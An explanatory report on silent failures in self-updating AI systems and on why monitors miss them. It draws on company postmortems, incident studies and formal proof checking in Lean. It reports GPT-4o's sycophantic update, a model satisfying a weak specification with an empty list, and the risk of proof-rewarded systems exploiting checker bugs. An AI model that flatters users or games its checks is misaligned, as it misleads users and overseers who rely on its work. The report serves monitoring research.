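# Visible and silent failure in AI systems that keep updating, and how to monitor them

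## What visible and silent failure mean in a system that keeps updating

Most software stays the same between releases, but some AI systems keep changing after release. A self-updating system is a learned system whose weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output), memory, instructions or code change after release, partly or wholly without human action. For example, it may retrain on new data or rewrite its own instructions. Any of these changes can improve the system or cause a regression, which is the loss of something the system did correctly before the update.

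Suppose a company has an automated support system that answers 10,000 requests a day, 92% of them correctly, which leaves 800 wrong answers. Every night a program retrains the model on recent conversations and deploys the new version.

One night the new version is saved in a file format that the server cannot read. The service crashes, every request returns an error code, and an engineer restores the old version within the hour. If traffic is even throughout the day, the company has failed about 400 customers. Some weeks later the training goes wrong again. This time the new version starts normally and responds as quickly and politely as usual, but it answers only 85% of requests correctly, and wrong answers rise from 800 a day to 1,500. The bad update does more damage in its first day than the crash did, but no request ends in an error, so nobody has a reason to investigate. After thirty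 days the company has sent out 21,000 more wrong answers than it would have with the old version.

### Failure relative to the checks in place

A visible failure, such as the crash, produces an explicit signal like an error, a rejected proof or an alarm. In a silent failure, such as the drop to 85%, every deployed check gives the result it would give if the system were working. The company's three checks measure whether the service responds, how many requests end in an error code, and how long a response takes. The crash changes the readings immediately, but the drop in quality doesn't change any of them.

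Now suppose that staff also compare 200 answers a day with the company's records. With the old version, they find between 176 and 192 correct answers on about 97 days in 100. With the bad version, they find about 170. The added check makes the failure visible, although the model and its mistakes have not changed. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on which checks are running, so it makes little sense to call one silent without naming them.

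Ordinary software has the same problem. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. A function that should return the entries stored beneath a given entry always returns an empty set. ZooKeeper's full test suite still passes, because the test for this function calls it only when there is nothing to return. A checker that runs alongside the program and keeps its own count of entries added and removed would expose the bug the first time the function's result didn't match that count.

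In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a silent failure they encountered in a gateway, the layer of software that passes requests on to several providers' language models. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the turn saved by the earlier one. Every request returned the web's standard success code, and response times and server health stayed normal. They found the fault only because they happened to be running a benchmark of conversational continuity, and its scores fell under heavy load. Pandey and Singh call a failure "loud" if standard production monitoring detects it and silent if it doesn't. This definition is reasonable, although it fixes the set of checks in advance. Their wider claim that the most severe gateway failures are silent is based on a catalogue of five entries,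 two of them silent.

It also matters who is looking. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, wrote about large cloud services, where a program that handles requests can hang while another part of the same machine goes on sending its regular "heartbeat" message. The failure detector reads the heartbeat and records a healthy machine, and the customer gets nothing. They distinguish the system's own observer from the "app", which can be any program or person using the system, and this gives four cases:

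| | The user finds no problem | The user finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The observer finds no problem | No apparent failure | Gray failure |
| The observer finds a problem | Early warning, or a false alarm | Recognised failure, such as a crash |

The support system does not fit this table well, because a customer may accept a confident but wrong account of the refund rules, and then neither side finds a problem even though the system has failed. The top left cell for a cloud service mostly holds machines that work or have minor faults whose effects nobody has noticed yet, but when users cannot judge a system's output, the cell can hold failures of any size.

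*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of a personal-assistant system that Wu owns and runs, counts a failure as silent when its error signal never reaches a human in a form that person can act on. An alarm in an unread log is silent by that definition, but this report counts it as visible and treats the company's response to it as the problem.

### The older vocabulary, and a trap in it

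*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a service failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, and a dependability failure as service failures that are more frequent or more harmful than is acceptable. Both terms are useful for learned systems, which always make some errors. Each of the 800 wrong answers on an ordinary day is a service failure. The rise to 1,500 is a dependability failure, but only because the company had accepted 800 and would not have accepted 1,500. A company that had never set an acceptable number would have trouble saying whether the second bad update failed at all.

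Their taxonomy also sorts failures by whether anything detects them. In a signalled failure, a mechanism in the system detects the loss and warns the user. Otherwise the failure is unsignalled. The mechanism can also go wrong, either by giving a false alarm or by giving no warning of a real failure, which is a miss.

The word "silent" can mislead. For Avižienis and colleagues, a silent failure is one in which the system delivers no service at all, and a fail-silent system is one that, to an acceptable extent, fails only in this way. *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems* (Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues, 1996) describes a node that either functions correctly or stops once it has detected an internal failure. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* describes a similar machine, the fail-stop processor, which halts rather than make an erroneous change that other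 processors might see, and they can detect that it has halted. Engineers go to some expense to build such machines because a stopped machine is much easier to work around than one that sends out wrong results.

The two vocabularies therefore use "silent" in nearly opposite senses. If the crashed support system had returned nothing, that would have been a silent failure in the older literature's terms. The drop to 85% would have been an unsignalled content failure, because the service arrived on time with the wrong content.

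Sabel and Marzullo (1994) point out that even a crash cannot be reliably detected in an asynchronous system, one with no upper bound on how long a message may take, because a stopped machine and a very slow one look alike from outside. They also show that one can build a substitute that no process inside the system can tell apart from true fail-stop behaviour, so the approach remains usable despite this limit.

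### Evaluation blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, attempts to state the idea formally for AI and is best read as a proposal. A failing system exhibits evaluation blindness with respect to a measurement if the measurement's values are indistinguishable, within some tolerance, from those of a system that is not failing, and no other signal reveals the difference. The measurement may be a training loss, a test score, a production alert or a combination.

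Bajaj turns this into a yes-or-no function, the detectability predicate. Let s be the state of the system and let M be the set of deployed checks M₁ to Mₙ, each with a reference distribution of the values it gives when all is well. Then

δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one check Mᵢ gives a value outside its reference distribution, and δ(s, M) = 0 otherwise.

A failure with δ = 0 is evaluation-blind, which is nearly the definition of silent failure given above. Bajaj counted 19 silent failures among 36 public incidents. For the support system at 85%, δ is 0 with the three original checks and 1 when the daily review of 200 answers is added.

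A daily review of 200 answers can miss a failure by chance. A system that is right 85% of the time will get at least 176 of the 200 right on about one day in seven, and on those days the review gives a normal reading. Describing a value as "outside" a distribution hides this uncertainty, because the label depends on where somebody draws the boundary. A boundary that catches more failures also produces more false alarms.

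The most useful part of the proposal is Bajaj's distinction between incidental and structural blindness. Blindness is incidental when the available signals would have revealed the failure but nobody installed the check, and a known monitor can fix it. It is structural when no function of the available signals can separate the failing state from a healthy one, so a new kind of measurement is needed. Huang and colleagues drew a similar distinction earlier, between gray failures that a better observer would catch and those in which each component can observe only part of the system.

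The boundary between structural and incidental blindness is less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends on what counts as available. The drop to 85% may well be structural if the company has only its server logs, but it is incidental if its staff could have read 200 answers a day. In Bajaj's leading example, a wrong averaging step in an open-source reinforcement learning library corrupted the training signal while the loss fell and the rewards rose as expected. A contributor noticed the fault by comparing the code with the published method. Bajaj classes it as structural, but the preprint's summary of cases lists an audit of the miscalculated ratio as one way to detect it. Anyone could have installed that audit, which makes the blindness look incidental.

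Whether a failure is visible can also depend on how much a company spends on checking. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely deployed language model that runs on the user's device, found that the model's confident errors look the same as its confident correct answers. No signal that was easy to compute from a single answer separated them, but asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers did provide a signal. A company that asked each question five times would pay for 50,000 answers a day instead of 10,000, and it would still miss any error that the model repeats consistently.

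### Four kinds of updating

The support system uses scheduled retraining. A program collects new data, trains a new version and replaces the old one at a set time. Both versions remain available for a while as complete files, so people can compare them on the same questions and go back to the old one if they have to.

Other systems make small adjustments to their weights while in use, after each request or batch. This produces a long series of slightly different models with no natural division into versions, so two customers who ask the same question an hour apart may get answers from different models. Operators can return to an earlier model only if someone saved a copy.

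Adding to a system's memory or list of rules doesn't change the model's weights. The system stores notes, past conversations or instructions as text and feeds some of them back to the model with later requests. The assistant Wu describes works this way, with a knowledge base of more than 1,100 notes and daily jobs in which a model writes syntheses from such material. An operator can read and delete a note, which nobody can do with a weight. But one bad note may affect only the requests that retrieve it, in which case the average score hardly changes.

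Finally, a system may rewrite its own code, including the instructions it works under and the tools it calls. A one-line edit can change every answer. It can also change how the system logs its work, handles errors or runs its tests.

All this doesn't fit easily into the older taxonomy. Avižienis and colleagues class every modification during use as maintenance, which in their scheme involves an external agent such as a repairman or a remote reload of software. A nightly training program could count as an external agent, but a system that edits itself could not.

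### What updating adds

If a failing system stays fixed, readings taken when it worked remain a fair standard. Updating removes that standard. Suppose each nightly update lowers the support system's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. That is 20 more wrong answers in 10,000, while chance alone moves the daily count by about 27 either way, so a comparison with yesterday's version will nearly always look fine. After 35 nights, accuracy has fallen to 85%. Comparing every version with the original would catch the decline, but the original also becomes outdated. When the company shortens its refund period, an answer that was right last month becomes wrong. Such changes over time, in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, are called drift. Bajaj's predicate takes the reference distribution as given, but in a self-updating system someone has to keep deciding what it is.

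The system's outputs can also enter the data it learns from. If the retraining program treats a conversation as solved whenever the customer stops writing, a wrong answer that convinced the customer is used as an example of a good answer in later training. Wu documents a version of this that happened through stored text, without changing the model's weights. A logging bug saved an error page in a cache, a language model treated the page as news, and the user received a fluent analysis of an invented crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu reports four such fabrications, all from one system whose operators classified the incidents themselves. They show that the mechanism exists but provide little evidence of how common it is.

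The checks may change as well. In the same system, 67 checks had been executing empty strings for months, so they tested nothing. An update can accidentally cause this, for instance by changing a log format that a check relies on. Souza and colleagues note a related weakness in checkers that keep their own record of a program's state. If the checker does not cover every operation that changes the state, its record becomes inaccurate, and it begins to raise false alarms or miss failures. An update can cause this by adding a single operation that the checker does not cover.

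Two procedures help catch these problems. A gate accepts or rejects an update before release, usually by comparing the candidate (the proposed version) with the incumbent (the version in use). A monitor watches the released system and raises an alarm. Starting the candidate would have been enough for a gate to catch the crashing update, but not the drop to 85%. A gate that scored a few hundred answers would have caught that drop. Some gates require a formal proof about the candidate, in which case a rejected proof is the visible signal.

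How much a gate can do depends on the kind of updating. Scheduled retraining leaves time for a gate, and a new note can wait in a queue until it has been checked. Weights that change after every request leave no time, so the company has to rely on the monitor alone unless it holds the changes back and releases them together, which amounts to scheduled retraining. A system that rewrites its own code does leave time for a gate, but the gate is also code, so the company has to keep it where the system cannot edit it.

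## How silent failures arise and how often they are found

A system that keeps updating can fail silently in four main ways. The infrastructure that builds and serves new versions may have a fault; an update may improve what the company measures but damage something it doesn't; the world may change while the system stays the same; or the system may learn from data shaped by its own earlier answers. Operators can ask which of their checks would detect each kind of failure.

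The most detailed public cases come from AI companies' accounts of their own mistakes. Engineers made most of the changes described, but the support system's nightly program follows much the same steps with fewer people watching. The companies chose what to publish, and outsiders cannot check most of the details.

### A faulty update pipeline

After a new version is trained, programs convert its files, compile it for particular chips, apply the settings for generating text and route requests to servers. Even if the training went perfectly, a fault in any of these steps can make the answers worse while the server still responds on time.

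Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which lowered the quality of some answers from its Claude language models in August and September 2025. In one of them, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs on 5 August. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a customer who got one bad answer was likely to get more.

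A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is very hard to see in a daily total. Suppose the support system misroutes 0.8% of its requests, or 80 a day, and gets only 46% of them right. That adds about 37 wrong answers a day, while chance alone moves the daily count of wrong answers by about 27. A daily review of 200 answers would include one or two of the misrouted requests. If the same fault affected 16% of requests, it would add about 740 wrong answers a day and lower accuracy to just under 85%.

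The second fault was a wrong setting, deployed on 25 August, that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of words that make up a model's text) that did not belong in the answer. For example, the reply to a question in English might contain a Thai word. Willison, who blogs about language models, calculated from the times in Anthropic's notice that one model, Claude Opus 4.1, gave degraded answers for 56.5 hours.

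A repair exposed the third fault. In December 2024 engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, which made a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results. Whether this bug appeared depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

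Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries changes on small groups of users first. The evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary variation, and the company did not open an investigation until late August. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between types of hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

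Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar problem the following spring in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. On 26 March 2026, engineers released a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive.

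The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The staff were therefore testing under different conditions from many customers. They needed more than a week to find the cause.

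### An update that improves the wrong thing

Training moves a model towards whatever raises its score. If the company scores the support system on customer ratings, the system may learn to promise refunds that the rules don't allow, because customers like hearing that they will get their money back. A gate that uses the same ratings will then approve the new version because these harmful promises raised its score.

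OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains such a model by having it write responses, rating them with several reward signals, and adjusting its weights so that highly rated responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

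The update generally scored well on OpenAI's prepared tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

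The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff monitoring early usage and feedback could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same episode, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

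A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. If people tend to like a model that agrees with them, more participants would only have made the preference for the new version more certain. A targeted test might have worked, such as asking the model the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and counting how often it sides with each. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness looks incidental, because somebody could have built the missing check. It was also partial, since the testers' unease was a signal, but OpenAI decided that the A/B results outweighed it. The company has since said it will block releases based on such qualitative evidence even when the numbers look good.

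Two other changes to Claude Code also involved a trade-off. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. Anthropic knew about the drop in intelligence but misjudged how much users would mind, so this was a bad decision rather than a silent failure.

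On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep text between the model's actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but the evaluations were too narrow. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in two models.

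### A changed world

Some failures happen without any update. The support system may keep all its skills while customers start asking about something new. Suppose the company launches a product that soon accounts for a tenth of all questions, and the system answers only 30% of those correctly. Overall accuracy drops to about 86%, but the system still scores 92% on a test of last year's questions. Nightly retraining will help only if somebody supplies correct answers about the new product.

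A change in use also contributed to the trouble with GPT-4o. OpenAI writes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery does more damage when someone asks whether to leave a marriage than when they ask about a spreadsheet. OpenAI tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but it had not adapted its release tests to the wider change. It gives no figures for the change, so it is hard to judge how much this contributed.

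When a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier can also change the model without notice. According to Bajaj, developers who used GPT-4 through OpenAI's service reported in March 2023 that it had begun to follow instructions differently and write code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. No production alert fired, and developers' forum posts revealed the change about 168 hours after it began. That figure is probably an estimate, since it is exactly a week and forum posts are weak evidence of when a change started. The case is still a useful warning that a company can have a regression when its own engineers have changed nothing.

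### Learning from its own influence

Once a system is in use, its own effects influence the data it collects. For example, a hospital might use a model to identify patients who are likely to die. If doctors act on a warning and save the patient, the record shows someone with alarming signs who survived. A new model trained on such records may underestimate how dangerous those signs are, and the records become more misleading as the warnings save more lives.

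The support system's failures are hard to detect because it counts a conversation as solved when the customer stops writing. Suppose customers accept every correct answer and 60% of the wrong ones. At 92% accuracy, the records show 96.8% of requests as solved. If accuracy falls to 85% but the answers become more persuasive, so that customers accept 80% of the wrong ones, the records show 97% solved. This looks like a slight improvement, but the number of wrong answers entering the training data as good examples has risen from 480 to 1,200 a day.

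OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a feedback loop with a mostly harmless symptom. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, the company looked into complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch. The level did not seem alarming, and the company traced the cause only months later, when GPT-5.4 used such words even more often.

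OpenAI traced the mentions of goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so they were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward signal for this personality scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses produced without those instructions.

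OpenAI also used responses written by its models as examples in later training, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and mentions of the creatures increased again in that model, although it never had that personality.

There is fairly strong evidence that the reward started the habit, but weaker evidence that recycled responses amplified it, because OpenAI does not report a comparison between models trained with and without them. The case was unusually easy to investigate, since anyone can count how often a model writes "goblin". A mistaken refund rule that spread in the same way would be harder to find, because the company would first have to know which rule to look for.

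### Who notices, and how long it takes

The dates in the two companies' accounts show how long each change lasted before a fix or the start of a rollback:

| Change | Start | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Wrong setting that corrupted tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Rewritten code that exposed a hidden bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 or 10 |
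| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Repeated clearing of old reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

Some of these fixes were completed later than the dates suggest. The fix for the misrouted requests did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, and the company did not undo the rewritten code for another model, Claude Opus 3, until 12 September. The two four-day cases were also easier to catch than a failure in the support system would be. ChatGPT had an enormous number of users, and the change in its manner was obvious to many of them. Anthropic's engineers were already investigating complaints when the company introduced the length limits.

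Users supplied most of the early evidence in these cases, as they did in the personal assistant that Wu runs. Wu's study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. To be included, an incident had to reach production, continue for some time while every automated indicator looked normal, and end with a full written analysis. By the end of the study the assistant had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks.

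The silent periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant finished a task and wrote "task complete" notes in a file whose name the surrounding software reserved for control instructions. This in effect changed the assistant's own instructions by accident, because any text in that file caused the software to tell the model to reply with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies, although every component was working as designed.

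The 60-day failure was in the backups to an external drive. The operating system was denying scheduled programs access, but Wu had to rule out six other explanations before finding this cause. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output. The software recorded this as normal, although a tool may return the same result when it is blocked as when it finds nothing.

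Wu argues that how long a failure stays silent depends less on how complex the code is than on how far the fault is from anything that observes it. The two cases fit this explanation, but the study provides little evidence about the longest silences. The assistant had been running only since early March, so no failure could have stayed hidden for more than about three months.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow summary or a missing report. Unit tests found almost none, partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that a test caught early would never have become silent.

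The same caution applies to Wu's review of the first 15 incidents. The main set of automated checks, as it stood before each incident, could not have fully prevented any of them and could have given partial warning of two. A list of failures that got past the checks will contain few that the checks could have stopped. The finding that nobody had thought to check the relevant property in 12 of the 15 cases is more informative. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again.

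Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, were the operators who classified these incidents, and Wu warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. That seems likely to matter for a business, because the owner of a personal assistant sees its output every day and knows what it normally looks like, while a customer of the support system may see one answer and never return.

### How common silent failures are

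Bajaj counted 19 silent failures among 36 public incidents, or 53%, which is the closest figure here to a general rate. The incidents came from court records, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and press reports. Bajaj looked for incidents with documented harm, which affects the result in ways that are hard to separate. A crash that engineers fix within an hour rarely reaches a court, so public records probably leave out many visible failures, and they also leave out every silent failure that nobody has discovered.

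The incidents also vary in kind. One source is the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose errors led to wrongful prosecutions of people who ran post offices. Horizon was conventional software, not a learned system. Another source is a court case about a lawyer who submitted citations invented by ChatGPT, an error that had nothing to do with an update. Even an accurate count of such incidents would not give the share of silent failures among systems that retrain every night.

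Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. An engineer at Meta, whose own research the preprint cites, then classified 20 of them using definitions of six types of failure, such as infrastructure or safety. The engineer reportedly agreed with Bajaj on the type every time, but we don't know whether a second person would have agreed on which incidents were silent.

The share of silent failures also depends on the definitions. Bajaj treats all five incidents in the "evaluation" category as silent by definition, because the broken part is the measurement itself. Without those five, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the sample size alone would leave the true share uncertain, with a range of roughly 37% to 68%.

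Bajaj points out that adding 14 composite incidents gives almost the same share, 52%. The preprint describes these incidents as built from anonymised company experience, but Bajaj constructed and labelled them too, so they are not independent support.

Bajaj describes a difference of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, between the detection times of infrastructure failures and evaluation failures. But the preprint's median detection times are 2 hours and 720 hours, which differ by a factor of 360. That is still a large gap, and it fits the companies' experience that crashes are found much sooner than bad answers.

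A real rate would require a defined group of systems, a fixed period of observation and a way of finding failures that doesn't depend on the systems' own alarms. A single company could start with a rough estimate by asking two teams to search the past year's records separately. Suppose one team finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, making 16 in total. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If its 10 failures are also about half of all those that occurred, there were about 20, and about four remain undiscovered. This estimate will probably be too low, because both teams are likely to find the same easy cases and miss the same difficult ones.

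## How a formal checker turns a regression into an error

Most of the silent failures above lasted until a person noticed something odd. In formal checking, people define a correct result so precisely that a program can check for it, and a wrong result causes an error as soon as the program examines it. This suits mathematical proofs and many computer programs, but it can cover only a small part of what a support system does.

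### Specification, proof and checker

Formal checking starts from a specification, a precise statement of what an output or system must satisfy. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines a program's specification as the types of its inputs and outputs and the conditions they must meet. A person or a language model writes the program and a proof that it meets those conditions, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof. In mathematics, the specification is the theorem itself, so the person or model writes only a proof.

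Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, has a small checker called the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. A model usually writes a proof as a series of short commands. Lean expands these into a complete chain of elementary steps, and the kernel compares each step with the rules of the logic. Verus, which checks Rust programs, and Dafny, which has its own language, instead derive the logical conditions that a program must meet and pass them to an automatic solver.

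Suppose a model has to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. It might write that the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 and that the pattern clearly continues. Many readers would find this convincing, but the claim is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. In Lean, "clearly continues" would have to become a step that derives the general claim from forty cases. No rule of the logic allows that step, so the kernel rejects the proof however fluently it is written.

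A wrong proof cannot pass unless the checker has a bug, though the checker often rejects sound arguments because their authors left out a step. This works well for a system that keeps updating, because the company doesn't have to trust the model that writes the proofs. It can replace that model every night as long as the specification and the checker stay the same. Every version is then held to the same standard, which would not be true if each were only compared with the previous day's version.

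### What the specification leaves out

Suppose a self-updating system maintains a program for sorting lists of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. An update then replaces the program with one that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the new program meets the specification. The checker accepts a very short proof of this and reports no error, even though the program no longer sorts anything.

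The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses both conditions to define a sorting algorithm for Rocq, another proof checker. A function f qualifies if, for every list l,

f(l) is a permutation of l, and f(l) is sorted.

One list is a permutation of another if every number occurs equally often in both. It is not enough for the two lists to contain the same numbers, because a program could then drop repeats. For the input 3, 1, 3, the conditions give these results:

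| Output | In order | Same numbers occur | Each occurs equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the full specification, a proof for the empty-list program would have to show that the number 3 occurs as often in an empty list as in 3, 1, 3, or that 0 = 2. Nobody can write such a proof, so the bad update now ends in an error.

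The second condition is also the harder one to prove. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) reports on student groups who verified two sorting programs. All groups with consistent specifications could prove that the output was sorted, but they had the most trouble proving that it was a permutation of the input. Some groups had written input requirements that contradicted one another. No input could meet them, so any claim about the output was trivially true and the checker accepted it.

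Language models also take advantage of weak specifications. One task in the benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues assembled asked for a program that sorts a list and removes repeats. The specification required the output to be in order, and it required that, for every number x,

x is in the output if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output.

A model's program returned the empty list, and Lean accepted it. No number is in an empty list or occurs in it exactly once, so both halves of the condition are always false and therefore agree. The specification allows any selection of the input's numbers, provided they are in order and without repeats. The task file included an example whose correct output was 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, and running it would have shown that the program was wrong.

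Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The sample was small, with five solutions for each language and source. It may also overstate the problem, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy and so more likely to appear among the successes.

A checker exposes only violations of the specification. The sorting specification sets no limit on running time, for example, so a program that takes a century to sort a thousand numbers would satisfy it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that ran a verified version of the compression library zlib on generated inputs. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the post reports no memory errors in the verified code over 105 million runs. The test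 did find two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker put the program out of service, which no one had written a specification to rule out. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run, which the proofs assume is correct.

### Placeholders, axioms and bugs in the checker

Lean allows an author to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. It also allows new axioms, which it accepts without proof. Either can make a false theorem look proved. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's editor does not show a blue check mark beside a theorem whose own proof contains "sorry", but it does show one if the theorem relies on another result whose proof contains it. A separate command lists every axiom behind a theorem, including a special entry if any proof is missing. A missing proof can therefore be a silent failure for someone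 who looks only at the check marks, and running the command makes it visible.

A gate can automatically reject shortcuts such as placeholders and assumptions. Bursuc and colleagues screened submissions for both and prevented the models from editing the specification. Otherwise, a model could have replaced a difficult condition with one that is always true.

The kernel is also a program, and several of its bugs came to light in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes one that a malicious program could use to make the kernel accept any theorem. Openwall (2026) reports that on 25 July someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The proof listed no suspicious axioms, and both the kernel and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted it. Three days later a programmer traced the result to a kernel bug. In September, Trail of Bits'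 *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, that made a false proof of the theorem look checked.

These false proofs were written to exploit bugs, which an ordinary mistake is unlikely to do. The danger is greater if a self-updating system is rewarded for every accepted proof, because training would favour an exploit as much as a real proof. For checking purposes, the Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment, confirms that it proves the original theorem and can run a second checker. A second checker helps when only one of the two has a bug, but the Collatz file passed both.

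### Counting the proofs that still pass

A rejected proof is visible at once, but a system can become worse at finding proofs without anyone noticing. Suppose a system attempts 100 theorems a night and proves 50, then proves only 40 after an update. The checker rejects each of the 60 failed attempts, but it rejected 50 the night before, so the log looks much the same. To notice the regression, somebody has to count the successful proofs, and the theorems have to be the same each night, because a harder set would also lower the count.

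In *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification*, Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2026) studied agents that repeatedly revised a proof-writing workflow, the code that looks up useful results, asks a language model for a proof, sends the proof to the checker and decides whether to try again. The model's weights stayed fixed. In an audit of five Lean runs, 27 of the 79 evaluated edits lowered the pass rate compared with the version they had modified. All five runs still ended with a higher pass rate than they began with, so anyone comparing only the first and last versions would have missed these regressions.

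Some of the 27 drops may be due to chance. *Design a verifier-guided Lean 4 proof workflow*, rsi-bench's task page for the Lean benchmark that Jiang and colleagues built on, tells agents to run all 54 practice theorems whenever they compare versions. In one run logged there, repeated tests of the same version differed by about three theorems. Jiang and colleagues describe an edit that removed earlier failed proofs and error messages from the model's last attempt. The score fell from 20 to 17 of the 54 theorems, and the agent undid the change, but that drop is no larger than the variation between repeated tests.

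The total can also hide losses. In another logged run, a revision lost three proofs that an earlier version had found, but its total fell only from 19 to 18, so it must have gained two others. Detecting regressions therefore requires a record of which theorems passed as well as how many. In a third run, three revisions in a row lowered the pass rate, from 38.9% to 29.6% overall, and the agent kept all three. Later changes raised it to 53.7%, but a company that released each version as it appeared would first have given its users three successively worse ones.

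A rejection does not identify the cause of a failure either, so someone who sees only the rejections might blame the language model for a fault in the workflow. The benchmark's starting workflow cut short any proof that contained a smaller proof, and the checker correctly rejected the fragments. In one run, fixing this fault alone raised the number of passes from 9 to 13.

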